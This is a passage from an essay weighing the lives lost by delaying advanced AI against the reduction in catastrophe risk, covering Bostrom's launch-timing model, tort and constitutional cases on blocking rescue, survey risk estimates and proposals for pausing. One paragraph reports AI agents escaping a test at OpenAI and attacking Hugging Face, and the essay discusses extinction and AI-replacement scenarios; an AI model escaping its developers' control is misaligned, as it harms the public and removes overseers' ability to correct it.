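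AI developers don't know that anyone is in their way. Suppose the road is covered in fog, and the trapped man is there with probability p. If even a tiny chance of killing a bystander were forbidden, no ambulance could answer a call. If the driver could go whenever that saved more lives on average, he could go even when he was certain to kill the man, since five lives would be saved and one lost. The highest acceptable value of p must therefore lie between 0 and 1.

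We can estimate it by giving each death the driver causes k times the weight of each death he allows. If S is the number of people he would save and N is the number he might kill, he may go on only if:

p × N × k < S

Here S is 5 and N is 1. Someone who thinks killing one person is permissible only if it saves more than ten others has a k of 10, and should let the driver go on if p is below 50 per cent. Someone who wouldn't kill one person even to save a hundred has a k of at least 100, so her threshold for p is 5 per cent or lower. These weights are crude, and most people would also want to know whether the driver could slow down.

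With AI, N may be far larger than S, because a catastrophe could kill everyone, while S counts only the people who would die because of the delay. Even someone who gives killing and letting die equal weight, with a k of 1, should then want developers to stop at a fairly low probability of catastrophe. How low depends on N and S. The probability p should include only the danger that stopping would remove, just as the woman protects nobody by stopping only the first jeep if a second is close behind on the same road.

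Accelerationists can object that she claims to see a man where the driver sees only fog. If her suspicion were enough, anyone could stop any rescue by imagining a victim. This is a good objection, so she needs evidence, and better evidence the more people are waiting for the jeep. But the driver can't refute her by refusing to look. AI developers have produced some of the evidence, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test at OpenAI. The incident is good evidence that developers can lose control of their systems, but much weaker evidence that a system could kill everyone.

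In Foot's case, the people in the water and the man on the road are different people, but with AI, those who need rescue and those put at risk overlap. Helen, the cancer patient whose drug arrives too late, would also die in a catastrophe. Since she has little time left, she might accept a risk that her healthy daughter would refuse. But her wish to live doesn't give her a right to have others endanger her daughter, just as it wouldn't give her a right to take her daughter's place in a lifeboat.

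### What the law says about blocking a rescue

American courts have long treated refusing to rescue someone differently from stopping a rescue. In *Osterlind v. Hill*, a Massachusetts case from 1928, a man rented a canoe to a customer who was very drunk. The canoe overturned, and the customer held on to it for about half an hour, shouting for help, before he drowned. The owner heard him but did nothing, and the court held that the owner had no duty to help. But in 1872 the same court had held a railway company liable because its train cut a hose that firefighters had laid across the track to put out a fire.

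Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, anyone who deliberately stops one person from giving another the aid they need to avoid physical harm is liable for the harm that follows. In *Soldano v. O'Daniels* (1983), a California court allowed a lawsuit over a bartender's refusal to let a man phone the police about a threat in a bar across the road, where someone was then shot dead. So although the critic on LessWrong was right that nobody can sue a scientist for retiring, people can sometimes sue those who block a rescue.

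In *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007), a group of patients tried to use this rule against the FDA in the D.C. Circuit. The group was named after Abigail Burroughs, a student who died of cancer at 21 after failing to get experimental drugs. It argued that terminally ill patients with no approved treatment left had a constitutional right to drugs that had passed phase 1 trials. A panel of the court revived the lawsuit in May 2006, in an opinion by Judge Judith Rogers. The full court reheard the case and ruled against the patients eight to two in August 2007.

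The majority found no such right in American history and tradition, since governments had long regulated drugs. It also rejected the comparison with preventing a rescue. The rule against preventing a rescue covers aid necessary to save someone, and nobody had shown that these drugs were safe, let alone effective. The FDA therefore needed only a rational basis for its restrictions, and protecting patients from unproven drugs was enough.

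Rogers dissented, joined by Chief Judge Douglas Ginsburg. She accused the majority of "a stunning misunderstanding of the stakes", in a passage reproduced in *Judge Rogers' Abigail Alliance Dissent*. The patients were asking the government only to stop interfering with their attempts to save their own lives, not to supply the drugs. She thought the court should consider the government's reasons for interfering after it had recognised the right, rather than count them against the right's existence. A legal scholar quoted in *No Constitutional Right to Drugs* found ample support for her view in earlier cases about people's freedom to protect their own health, including *Roe v. Wade*. The majority relied instead on cases that had denied patients medical marijuana.

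Rogers's comparison is better when a drug exists, a company is willing to provide it and the patient accepts the danger. In 2018 Congress moved partway towards her position with the Right to Try Act, which lets some patients seek such drugs without the FDA's permission. The Act doesn't require companies to supply them, so it still treats blocking help differently from declining to give it.

Her argument is much less useful against a pause in AI, because people who take an unproven drug mainly risk their own lives, while a developer who trains a dangerous model also risks other people's. The majority's reasoning is a further obstacle, because if a drug that has passed phase 1 isn't yet necessary aid, a drug that nobody has discovered certainly isn't.

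### Can a government say that it merely let people die?

A government chooses whether to ban AI, restrict it or leave it alone. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), the American law professors Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argue that governments can't excuse a policy choice by calling it an omission. They were writing about the death penalty. One study had estimated that each execution prevented about 18 murders. If that was true, they argued, a state that refused to execute murderers was choosing a policy under which more innocent people died, and it couldn't escape responsibility by pointing out that the murderers had killed them.

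On this view, a government can't blame patients' deaths on their diseases if it pauses AI, or an AI disaster on the developers if it leaves them alone, since leaving them alone is also a policy. Accelerationists who use the argument therefore have to accept that governments are as responsible for the deaths they permit as for those that follow from a ban. That undermines the claim that a pause kills in a way that leaving AI alone doesn't, and leaves the question of which policy leads to fewer deaths.

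Carol Steiker, another law professor, replied the same year in *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required*. She accepted that governments have special responsibilities but argued that executing a prisoner is still morally different from failing to deter a murder. An execution is a purposeful killing, and the state doesn't intend the deaths of the people it fails to protect. She also thought that the argument would commit its supporters to much more brutal punishments, provided that these deterred enough crime. (The evidence for deterrence was weak too. John Donohue and Justin Wolfers showed that modest changes to the statistical methods could make the effect disappear or reverse.)

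Under Steiker's distinction, pausing AI isn't murder. An execution fails if the prisoner survives, but a pause could achieve everything its supporters want even if another treatment saved every waiting patient. The government must still justify the deaths it foresees.

American courts sometimes accept that a government merely failed to act. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), a father beat his four-year-old son so badly that the boy suffered permanent brain damage, after social workers had received repeated reports of abuse. The Supreme Court held that the county hadn't violated the boy's constitutional rights, because the Constitution gave it no general duty to protect him from private violence.

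A year later, in *Ross v. United States*, a federal appeals court let a claim proceed against a county that had blocked a rescue. A 12-year-old boy had fallen into Lake Michigan, and he died after a sheriff's deputy stopped rescuers on the shore from going in after him because county policy was to wait for its own divers.

A government that declines to fund medical AI can defend itself as the county did in *DeShaney*. But banning AI stops people who were ready to act, so the government needs a better reason than the county had in *Ross*, where volunteer divers had offered to go in at their own risk. If AI developers are endangering the public, the government has a reason that the county lacked.

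## When would waiting save more lives than it costs?

Delaying AI can cause deaths by postponing cures, but it can also prevent deaths if developers use the time to make a catastrophe less likely. With 8.2 billion people alive, lowering the probability that AI kills everyone by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average. A one-year delay causes at most 62 million extra deaths, so it prevents more deaths than it causes if it lowers that probability by more than 0.76 percentage points (62 million ÷ 8.2 billion).

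That threshold assumes AI would eventually prevent every death. If it would prevent a tenth of them, a year's delay leads to 6.2 million extra deaths, and a fall in risk of 0.076 points is enough to make up for them. In the symbols of the delay formula, with N for the number of people alive, waiting saves lives on balance if:

fall in catastrophe risk > a × D × d ÷ N

This comparison uses average outcomes. A delay that lowers the risk by one percentage point has a 99% chance of saving nobody from AI and a 1% chance of saving everybody, while the deaths from late cures are much more certain. Someone who prefers a sure benefit to a gamble might therefore want a larger fall in risk before agreeing to wait. Someone else might accept a smaller one, because a catastrophe that kills everyone leaves nobody to mourn, rebuild or have children.

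### Ten points for a year, or one point for a decade

Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point.

The one-year delay is easy to justify because it saves 820 million lives on average and leads to at most 62 million extra deaths. The ten-year delay saves 82 million lives on average. If AI would have prevented every death during those ten years, the delay leads to 620 million extra deaths, and Barnett is right to reject it. If AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, the delay leads to 62 million extra deaths and saves more lives than are lost. The numbers of lives saved and lost are equal when AI would have prevented about 13 per cent of deaths.

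Barnett argues for a high figure because nearly every story in which AI kills everyone requires it to be extraordinarily capable, for example at building molecular machines. A system that capable could presumably also cure ageing, so we can't assume both that AI is powerful enough to threaten everyone and that it would prevent only a tenth of deaths. This is a good point but not a conclusive one. Killing people can take less skill than keeping them alive, since a released pathogen needs no clinical trials, hospitals or nurses.

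The thresholds also change if we count years of life instead of lives. The average person has about 40 years left, and would lose all of them in a catastrophe. Suppose the people who die waiting for a cure would have gained ten years each. Each of them then loses a quarter as much as the average person would in a catastrophe, so the fall in risk needed to justify a one-year delay drops to 0.19 percentage points, or 0.019 if AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths. If AI would reverse ageing, everyone who dies early loses about the same very large number of years, whether they die from disease or from AI, so the thresholds are the same as when we count lives.

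### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

Estimates of the risk of catastrophe from AI differ so much that they support opposite policies. Barnett thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction. Bostrom says that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard disaster as almost certain. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for a global ban on advanced AI. Amodei estimates the risk at 1 in 4, but his estimate includes outcomes that most people would survive.

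Survey estimates also vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave 0.38 per cent. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and their median estimate was 5 per cent for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Both surveys predate the systems and accidents that changed Amodei's mind about the pace of AI development.

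How much a delay would help depends on how fast the risk falls while people wait, which nobody has measured. If a year of safety work removed a tenth of the risk, for example, a 5 per cent risk would fall to 4.5 per cent.

| Source of the estimate | Catastrophe risk | Lives a one-year delay saves on average |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 3 million |
| AI experts, 2022 | 3% | 25 million |
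| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 41 million |
| Amodei, if all of his risk were extinction | 25% | 205 million |

The delay itself leads to between 6.2 million and 62 million extra deaths. Waiting causes more deaths than it prevents in either case if we use the superforecasters' figure, but prevents more than it causes if we use Amodei's. The experts' and researchers' figures fall in between, and with those the answer depends on how much AI would improve medicine.

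### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom's 2026 paper makes the same comparison in years of life and looks for the best date to launch superintelligence. He takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people alive now. He compares the decision to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass. The operation might kill the patient, but without it the disease will. Bostrom thinks this comparison is better than the one some critics of AI development have made to Russian roulette, because people can stay safe by refusing to play Russian roulette but will still die of something if they refuse superintelligence.

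The comparison to surgery is fair for a person who is already dying, but it fits humanity less well, because a failed launch would also kill healthy children with most of their lives ahead of them. A surgeon also operates on one patient at a time, so he or she can learn from a death before treating the next.

In the simplest model, the choice is between launching now and never launching. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, from a global life expectancy of about 73 and a median age of a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, they can expect 1,400 more years. With a probability x that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy if:

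(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The threshold is so high because the life people could gain is 35 times as long as the life they would be risking. If superintelligence added only 20 years, raising life expectancy from 40 more years to 60, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

In the discussion under the paper, a commenter objected to treating a 97 per cent risk as acceptable. Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching would lengthen people's lives on average, given its assumptions, and that it leaves out a great deal that matters. He also writes in the paper that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

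The commenter had a good test of whether average lifespan alone is enough to judge by. According to a footnote in the paper, x can stand for the share of people who die as well as the chance that everyone does. The same calculation would therefore favour killing 97 per cent of humanity for certain to give the rest 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would find that monstrous, even though it is better in one respect than a 97 per cent chance of extinction, because it is certain to leave survivors who can have children. Bostrom answered that setting out to kill people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that many people care about how unequal the outcomes are. Both answers are reasonable, and both rely on values that the calculation leaves out.

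### When to stop waiting

Developers could launch advanced AI now, later or never. If safety research lowers the risk over time, the question is how long to wait, because a longer delay makes the launch safer but also leaves people living longer with illnesses that AI might cure.

Let m0 be the share of people who die each year before the launch, and m1 the share who die each year after a successful one. At a constant death rate m1, people live another 1/m1 years on average. Bostrom sets m1 at 1/1,400, which gives an average of 1,400 years. Let P be the probability that a launch today kills everyone. If the launch happens today, a person's expected remaining life is (1 − P) ÷ m1.

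Now suppose we wait one more year, during which P falls by an amount f. Three things change:

- People live through the extra year, which adds about one year each.
- A share m0 of them die before the launch and lose the life it would have given them, which costs m0 × (1 − P) ÷ m1.
- The survivors face a smaller risk, which adds f ÷ m1.

Waiting is worthwhile if the gains exceed the loss. Multiplying everything by m1 gives a simple rule, which is to keep waiting as long as:

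f > m0 × (1 − P) − m1

(For a short wait we can ignore the small overlap between the people who die during it and the fall in risk.)

This is the earlier break-even with two corrections. The factor (1 − P) appears because a person who dies while waiting loses nothing from the delay if the launch would have killed her anyway. The final term is the value of the extra year, which is tiny next to 1,400 years.

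The rule agrees with the formula in Bostrom's first appendix. He assumes that the risk starts at p0 and shrinks at a constant proportional rate r, so that it falls by r × P a year. Putting r × P in place of f, and solving for the moment when the two sides are equal, gives the risk at which waiting should end:

P = (m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + r)

The time it takes the risk to fall from p0 to that level is his optimal delay:

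t = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) ÷ (m0 − m1)]

If the logarithm comes out at zero or below, the risk is already low enough and the best time to launch is now.

In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, to 18 per cent, then 16.2 and so on, the best wait is 8.1 months. At the same rate of decline, the best wait is 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50 per cent, and zero if it starts at 5 per cent. Faster research can shorten the wait because the work is done sooner. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best wait is 3.9 years if the risk halves every year and about a year if it falls by 99 per cent a year. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, waiting achieves so little that it is better to launch at once, with the risk still at 50 per cent.

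### The death rate in the model is too high

These short waits depend heavily on m0, the annual death rate. Bostrom sets it at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, because a constant rate at that level gives a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. The real rate is about 0.76 per cent. In a world of 8.2 billion people, Bostrom's rate would mean 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number.

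In the example where the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, using today's death rate in the same formula raises the optimal wait from 8 months to about 11 years. The risk at launch is then about 6 per cent instead of 18.6 per cent.

A constant death rate of 0.76 per cent can't be right for long either, since it would mean that people live another 132 years on average. Real death rates are low for the young and climb steeply with age. But the waiting rule depends only on how many people die during the next year, so today's rate is the right one to use for a decision about that year. Over a longer wait, people now alive grow older and their death rate rises. If it had reached 1 per cent by the launch, the best wait in the example would be between eight and nine years, which is still much closer to 11 years than to 8 months.

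### Valuing later years less

So far, a year of life lived in the year 3000 has counted as much as one lived next year. Many people care less about the distant future, so Bostrom next discounts each year of life by 3 per cent for every year it lies ahead. A year of life a century from now then counts for about a twentieth of one today.

Discounting future years greatly reduces the value of a much longer life. Forty expected years of ordinary life are worth about 18 undiscounted years, and 1,400 years are worth only about 33. In the choice between launching now and never launching, the highest risk worth taking therefore falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. The 97 per cent figure holds only if people value their lives centuries from now as highly as their lives next year.

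Superintelligence might also make life better. Bostrom considers the case where a year of life after the launch is worth two years before it. With discounting, this makes people more impatient, because they want the better life to start soon. The table shows how this changes the optimal wait in the same example. The left column has Bostrom's results, and the right column uses his formulas with today's death rate.

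| Assumptions | With 2.5% dying each year | With 0.76% dying each year |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 8 months | 11 years |
| 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 13.6 years |
| 3% discounting, and life twice as good after the launch | No wait | 2.4 years |

At today's death rate, the better quality of life shortens the wait from 13.6 years to 2.4. The deaths during the wait are the same in both rows. Someone who argues for speed on these grounds is mostly saying that people shouldn't have to wait for a better life. That is a respectable reason to hurry, but it is different from claiming that caution causes deaths.

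People may also value each extra year less the more years they have. Bostrom points out that few of us would bet our lives on a coin toss to double our remaining years. He allows for this with a function from health economics in which the value of a lifespan rises more slowly than its length. With the other assumptions in the last row of the table, this lengthens the best wait in the example from zero to 1.1 years at his death rate.

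The adjustment assumes fairly mild risk aversion. If we apply it to lifespan alone, without discounting, it implies that a person would accept a 40 per cent chance of dying immediately to double her remaining years. Some people with terminal cancer might agree, but I doubt many healthy 30-year-olds would. Stronger risk aversion would mean a longer wait.

### A short pause at the end

In the models above, safety improves at a steady pace. Bostrom thinks it will improve fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the actual system and use it to help with their work. Before then, they have to experiment on weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. He expects progress to slow again after a year or so, once they have solved the easier problems.

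To quantify this, he assumes that the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI becomes possible, 25 per cent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 per cent a year for the five years after that, and 2 per cent a year from then on. At those rates, a risk of 20 per cent drops to about 14 per cent after 3.6 months and about 10.5 per cent a year later. Across his eight scenarios, the best pause ranges from zero to 1.3 years if the starting risk is 20 per cent, and from 3.6 months to 4.1 years if it is 50 per cent. He therefore advises moving quickly until AGI is possible and then slowly towards full deployment.

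This result depends less on the inflated death rate. Bostrom also ran the same scenarios with the death rate falling to one in 1,400 people a year, far below the real rate, as soon as AGI is possible. For a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best pause was still only 3.6 months to 3.3 years. The pauses stay short because he assumes that most of the safety gains come early and that people discount the future. With a lower discount rate of 1.5 per cent, the longest pause grows to 6.3 years.

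The argument depends mostly on the assumed burst of safety progress, which Bostrom presents as plausible, not as measured. If the burst is real, a delay now, such as Anthropic's six weeks, improves safety less than the same delay would during the burst. Amodei made a similar judgment about a pause in 2023. But if developers can't recognise the right moment, or can't stop when it comes, a plan to pause later may result in no pause. Bostrom puts the leading developer's advantage at a few months, so a pause of 1.3 years would require rivals to stop as well.

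Bostrom also considers what happens if people can speed up the stage before AGI. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and AGI otherwise five years away, the best plan in his model is to have AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Nobody can have AGI at once, so the result shows that a faster approach to AGI is better in the model, not what a laboratory could do. His analysis comes closest to accelerationism here, and it also depends most on the pause actually happening.

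A fixed pause also can't be adjusted as people learn more about the risk. In another version of the model, nobody knows the true risk at the start, and researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The tests usually show correctly whether the system is dangerous. The best plan is to launch early after good results and keep waiting after bad ones. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, it brings the launch forward by about two years, because without tests people would have waited longer as a precaution. A law based on test results would be better than a fixed pause, provided that officials and companies are willing to act on a failed test.

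### Who should want to go first?

The best launch date for a person depends on their age, and may differ from the best date for the average person. If the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year, then under the waiting rule an 85-year-old with a 10 per cent chance of dying in the next year should favour a launch at any risk below about 48 per cent. A healthy 20-year-old already has roughly the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. Until age raises her death rate, she gains years of life by waiting as long as the risk is falling, however slowly.

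Many moral philosophers think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view known as prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from a success, and many of them can't wait for better odds. He finds that people in poor countries can expect fewer remaining years on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

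This assumes that a successful launch helps everyone immediately. If rejuvenation took 20 years to reach poor countries, as some medicines have, people there would face the full risk on the first day but wait decades for the benefit, and many of the oldest would die before it arrived. The prioritarian argument would then be much weaker.

The best length of wait also depends on who counts as badly off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, a person of 80 has had a full life, while a child killed in a catastrophe has not. He accepts that this view would make the best wait significantly longer, but he rejects it because he thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly due to illness, loneliness and loss of independence, all of which he expects superintelligence to relieve. His reply is persuasive if AI restores old people to youthful health. If it only gives them a few more years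 of frailty, the reply fails and the young have the stronger claim.

He gives a good example against simply favouring whoever has lived less. Two people, aged 10 and 20, have a genetic disease that will kill each at 30. There is only one dose of a treatment that would let either live to 50. It seems wrong to say the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because he has lived less so far, since both would otherwise die at the same age.

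### What if medicine improves without superintelligence?

Critics on LessWrong complained that the paper neglects other ways of living longer. One pointed out that Bostrom models safety progress in detail but never estimates the chance that ordinary biotechnology, or AI weaker than superintelligence, will slow ageing in the next few decades. Several others mentioned cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later.

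Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if we became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, since most people could then expect to live to see it. He considers such a medical breakthrough more plausible if AGI is decades away, and noted in reply to a comment that progress in longevity medicine has so far been slow.

The critics are right that the main calculation should include the probability that other medical advances will lower the death rate. If they had already halved today's rate, the best wait in the example with a 20 per cent risk and no discounting would be nearly 19 years instead of 11. Even a moderate chance of such progress should lengthen the wait somewhat. But if the medical breakthroughs need the same general-purpose AI, as Barnett believes, a pause would delay them too, and patients couldn't count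 on them to lower the death rate during the wait.

### Growth is worth less risk than survival

The economist Charles Jones studied a related choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In Bostrom's summary, a planner who wants to maximise total well-being can run an AI that speeds up economic growth, but each year of running it carries the same small risk of extinction. She has to decide how many years to run it before switching it off. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, the chance of extinction would be 10 per cent over ten years and 33 per cent over 40 years.

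The answer depends strongly on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. A second car, for example, matters less to a family than the first did. If the value of money falls off quickly, the planner soon has little to gain from more growth, while everyone's life is still at stake, so she stops early. But if the AI also lowers death rates, she should accept a much larger total risk, because extra years of healthy life keep most of their value even when people are already rich, and years of life are also what the risk threatens.

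Jones models a risk that recurs every year, while Bostrom models a single risk at launch, so their numbers aren't comparable. Both agree that health gains justify far more risk than wealth gains, so if a pause mostly delays cheaper goods and faster growth, even a small reduction in catastrophe risk may justify it. The case for acceleration is strong only if the medical benefits are large.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

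In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to Bostrom's decision to count only people alive today. Haggstrom cares about future generations, and he thinks most people would refuse even a small chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom never asks for their consent. He finds the focus on people alive today out of character for Bostrom, whose earlier work stressed the well-being of the vast number of people who might live in the far future.

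The best-known statement of that earlier position is *Astronomical Waste* (2003), in which Bostrom took the impersonal view, which also counts possible future lives. If humanity survives, it could spread through space and last for billions of years. A delay of a few years would lose a tiny fraction of that future, while extinction would lose all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 10 million years. On this view, the 62 million deaths during a year's delay are still terrible, but almost any reduction in extinction risk outweighs them.

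Waiting for millions of years may still be unwise, because something else could wipe out humanity in the meantime. In a model by Damon Binder that Bostrom cites, people should stop waiting once another year's delay would raise their chance of surviving AI, in relative terms, by no more than the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that other risk is 0.1 per cent a year, and the AI risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its level each year, the best wait is about 29 years, when the AI risk is just under 1 per cent.

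Barnett gives two reasons for rejecting the impersonal argument for delay. First, he thinks nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, and he notes that we wouldn't accept a devastating war today because of such a prediction. Second, he thinks an asteroid could leave the Earth lifeless, but an AI that killed everyone might build its own civilisation and settle the galaxy. He says this would be a disaster for the people it killed but wouldn't leave the future empty, so we should weigh their lives against the lives that faster AI would save.

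His point about prediction applies better to most policies than to this one. We can't tell what a housing law will do in a thousand years, but if everyone dies, we know there will be no people later. The replacement argument is harder to answer because it is about whether that would be so bad. It depends on whether the AIs would be conscious and whether they would care about anything worth caring about. Barnett thinks it is mere prejudice to assume that they wouldn't. But if there is a 50 per cent chance that their civilisation would be worthless, and otherwise it would be as good as ours, extinction still loses half of the future's value on average. The impersonal argument would still easily hold. To defeat it, Barnett would have to show that an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as a human one on average, and uncertainty about the AIs isn't enough to show that.

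Most people probably hold neither view in its pure form. They care most about themselves and their families, and somewhat about whether humanity carries on. A LessWrong commenter applied this to Bostrom's basic model by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for future generations. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, and the death rate is Bostrom's high one, people alive today do best if the launch comes after about nine years, when the risk is 32 per cent. Their expected lifespan is then 774 years on average. If they accept 696 years instead, the launch can wait until about year 22, when the risk is 16 per cent.

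## Which trade-offs does each side leave out?

The break-even calculation requires estimates of both how many people a delay would save and how many would die because of it. People who argue about AI in public often give only one of these numbers. Critics of Andreessen's manifesto accuse him of counting only the benefits of speed, while accelerationists reply that advocates of caution talk as if waiting did no harm.

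### What Andreessen leaves out

The lines about AI in Andreessen's manifesto mention several kinds of death that AI could prevent but none that it could cause. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* accuses him of attacking a strawman, arguing that reasonable people like technology in general and disagree about how to use it. One of its examples is machine vision, which helps driverless cars see but, according to the article, is mostly used for surveillance that is biased against minorities. The article gives no figures to support "mostly". But Andreessen counts only the safer roads that faster progress in machine vision would bring, and leaves out the additional surveillance it would also bring if the article is even partly right.

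Axios thinks Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" would have made a powerful argument if it had stopped after describing the lives AI could save. But it also lists "risk management", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" as enemies. Andreessen's firm has a written code of ethics, and he sits on the board of Meta, which employs many people to work on trust and safety. In practice, he seems to accept that some caution is worthwhile despite its drawbacks, but the manifesto doesn't explain how to tell which kinds are.

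Whether faster AI saves lives also depends on whether the AI turns out well. Amodei discusses the dangers at length, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts that AI will go well if everyone does their job and hardly argues for it. Anyone who cites future cures as a reason for speed needs that argument, because an AI programme that ends in disaster won't produce them.

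Even someone who only wants AI as soon as possible has a reason for some caution. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) has the tagline "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." An accident could lead regulators to halt a whole industry, much as Cruise lost its permits after one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian. Suppose a developer can save two months by skipping a test, but an accident would lead to a two-year ban. Skipping the test brings AI sooner on average only if it raises the chance of such an accident by less than about 8 percentage points.

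### Protective technologies first

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responded to the manifesto a month later in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He agrees with Andreessen that delaying technology does great harm. But he doesn't think the profit motive will reliably produce technologies in a good order, and he wants people to speed up those that make defending easier than attacking. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that is harder to hack. He calls this approach d/acc, where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential.

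Many of these technologies would save lives even if AI never threatened anyone. Cleaner air would prevent ordinary flu as well as slow the spread of an engineered virus. These technologies could also shorten a pause. If a new model is dangerous partly because it could help someone make a biological weapon, a country with good air filters and fast vaccine production can safely release the model sooner.

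The proposal has limits. Attack and defence often depend on the same knowledge. A researcher who learns how a virus evades the immune system could use this to design a vaccine or a worse virus. Air filters also wouldn't help against a superintelligence that its developers had lost control of. In January 2025 Buterin wrote that if making companies legally liable for AI's harms wasn't enough, he would favour being able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. That is far more drastic than the waiting period Amodei put to Congress.

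### Can medicine go ahead while general AI waits?

When Andreessen writes that "any deceleration" causes deaths, he doesn't distinguish between building more powerful AI models and using existing ones. Companies could stop building more powerful models while everyone kept using the ones they have, as the careers charity 80,000 Hours points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). The charity thinks today's models could transform science and medicine even if no new ones were built. If so, patients would miss out only on the further benefits of newer models.

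In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes compulsory tests for the most powerful models, but faster approval for the drugs AI helps to discover. He writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, partly because regulators assume that candidates often fail. He suggests that regulators prepare now to accept computer predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests, and control groups built from data in place of some newly recruited patients.

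Suppose these reforms saved two years and a pause in AI cost one. Patients would get the drugs a year earlier than with neither. An accelerationist can answer that reform without a pause would be better still, so the pause still costs them a year. That is correct, but it also means that speeding up AI isn't the only way to save these patients, and the alternative doesn't require anyone to train a more dangerous model. (It has dangers of its own, as Vioxx showed.)

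Barnett expects general-purpose agents to do much more for health than tools such as AlphaFold. He argues that people fear these agents because of the same abilities that make them useful, so removing the danger would also make them less useful.

So far, specialised AI has a better record in medicine than general-purpose models. Rentosertib, the lung drug with promising phase 2 results, came from software built for drug discovery. Results published in 2025 from a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women showed that radiologists who used specialised software found 29 per cent more breast cancers. OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic company Penda Health studied almost 40,000 patient visits in Nairobi, and reported in 2025 that clinicians with access to a general-purpose model made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors. But their patients weren't measurably more likely to feel better afterwards.

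In 2026 UpDoc announced what it called the first FDA-cleared clinical AI platform, according to a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #175*. Its agents can adjust medication and order lab tests under a doctor's supervision. The clearance allows UpDoc to sell the platform, but it isn't evidence that patients live longer.

This is only weak evidence against Barnett, because specialised tools have had years longer to get through trials, and the agents he has in mind are only beginning to exist. But his claim that usefulness and danger go together seems too strong. An agent that reads records and orders tests for a hospital doesn't need to help train its own successor. Amodei's waiting period would only keep a new model out of AI research, so hospitals could in principle use the model during that time. Barnett's argument works better against a halt to training, since doctors would then get no new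 models.

### What waiting costs

People who want a slower pace often judge a proposal by how much time it buys. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), by Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that Amodei's waiting period would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, and that Anthropic's six-week training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians from a model, and Lifland stresses how uncertain the waiting-period figures are. He calls the waiting period helpful and recommends a longer one.

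But patients would also have to wait those months for new treatments. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of all deaths, and treatments are delayed as long as capabilities are, the delay formula gives 1.8 to 2.6 million extra deaths for the waiting period and 34,000 to 51,000 for Anthropic's delay. The waiting period could still be well worth it, because reducing the risk of catastrophe by about 0.03 percentage points would offset even the higher figure. However, Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and under the same assumptions each year adds 6.2 million deaths.

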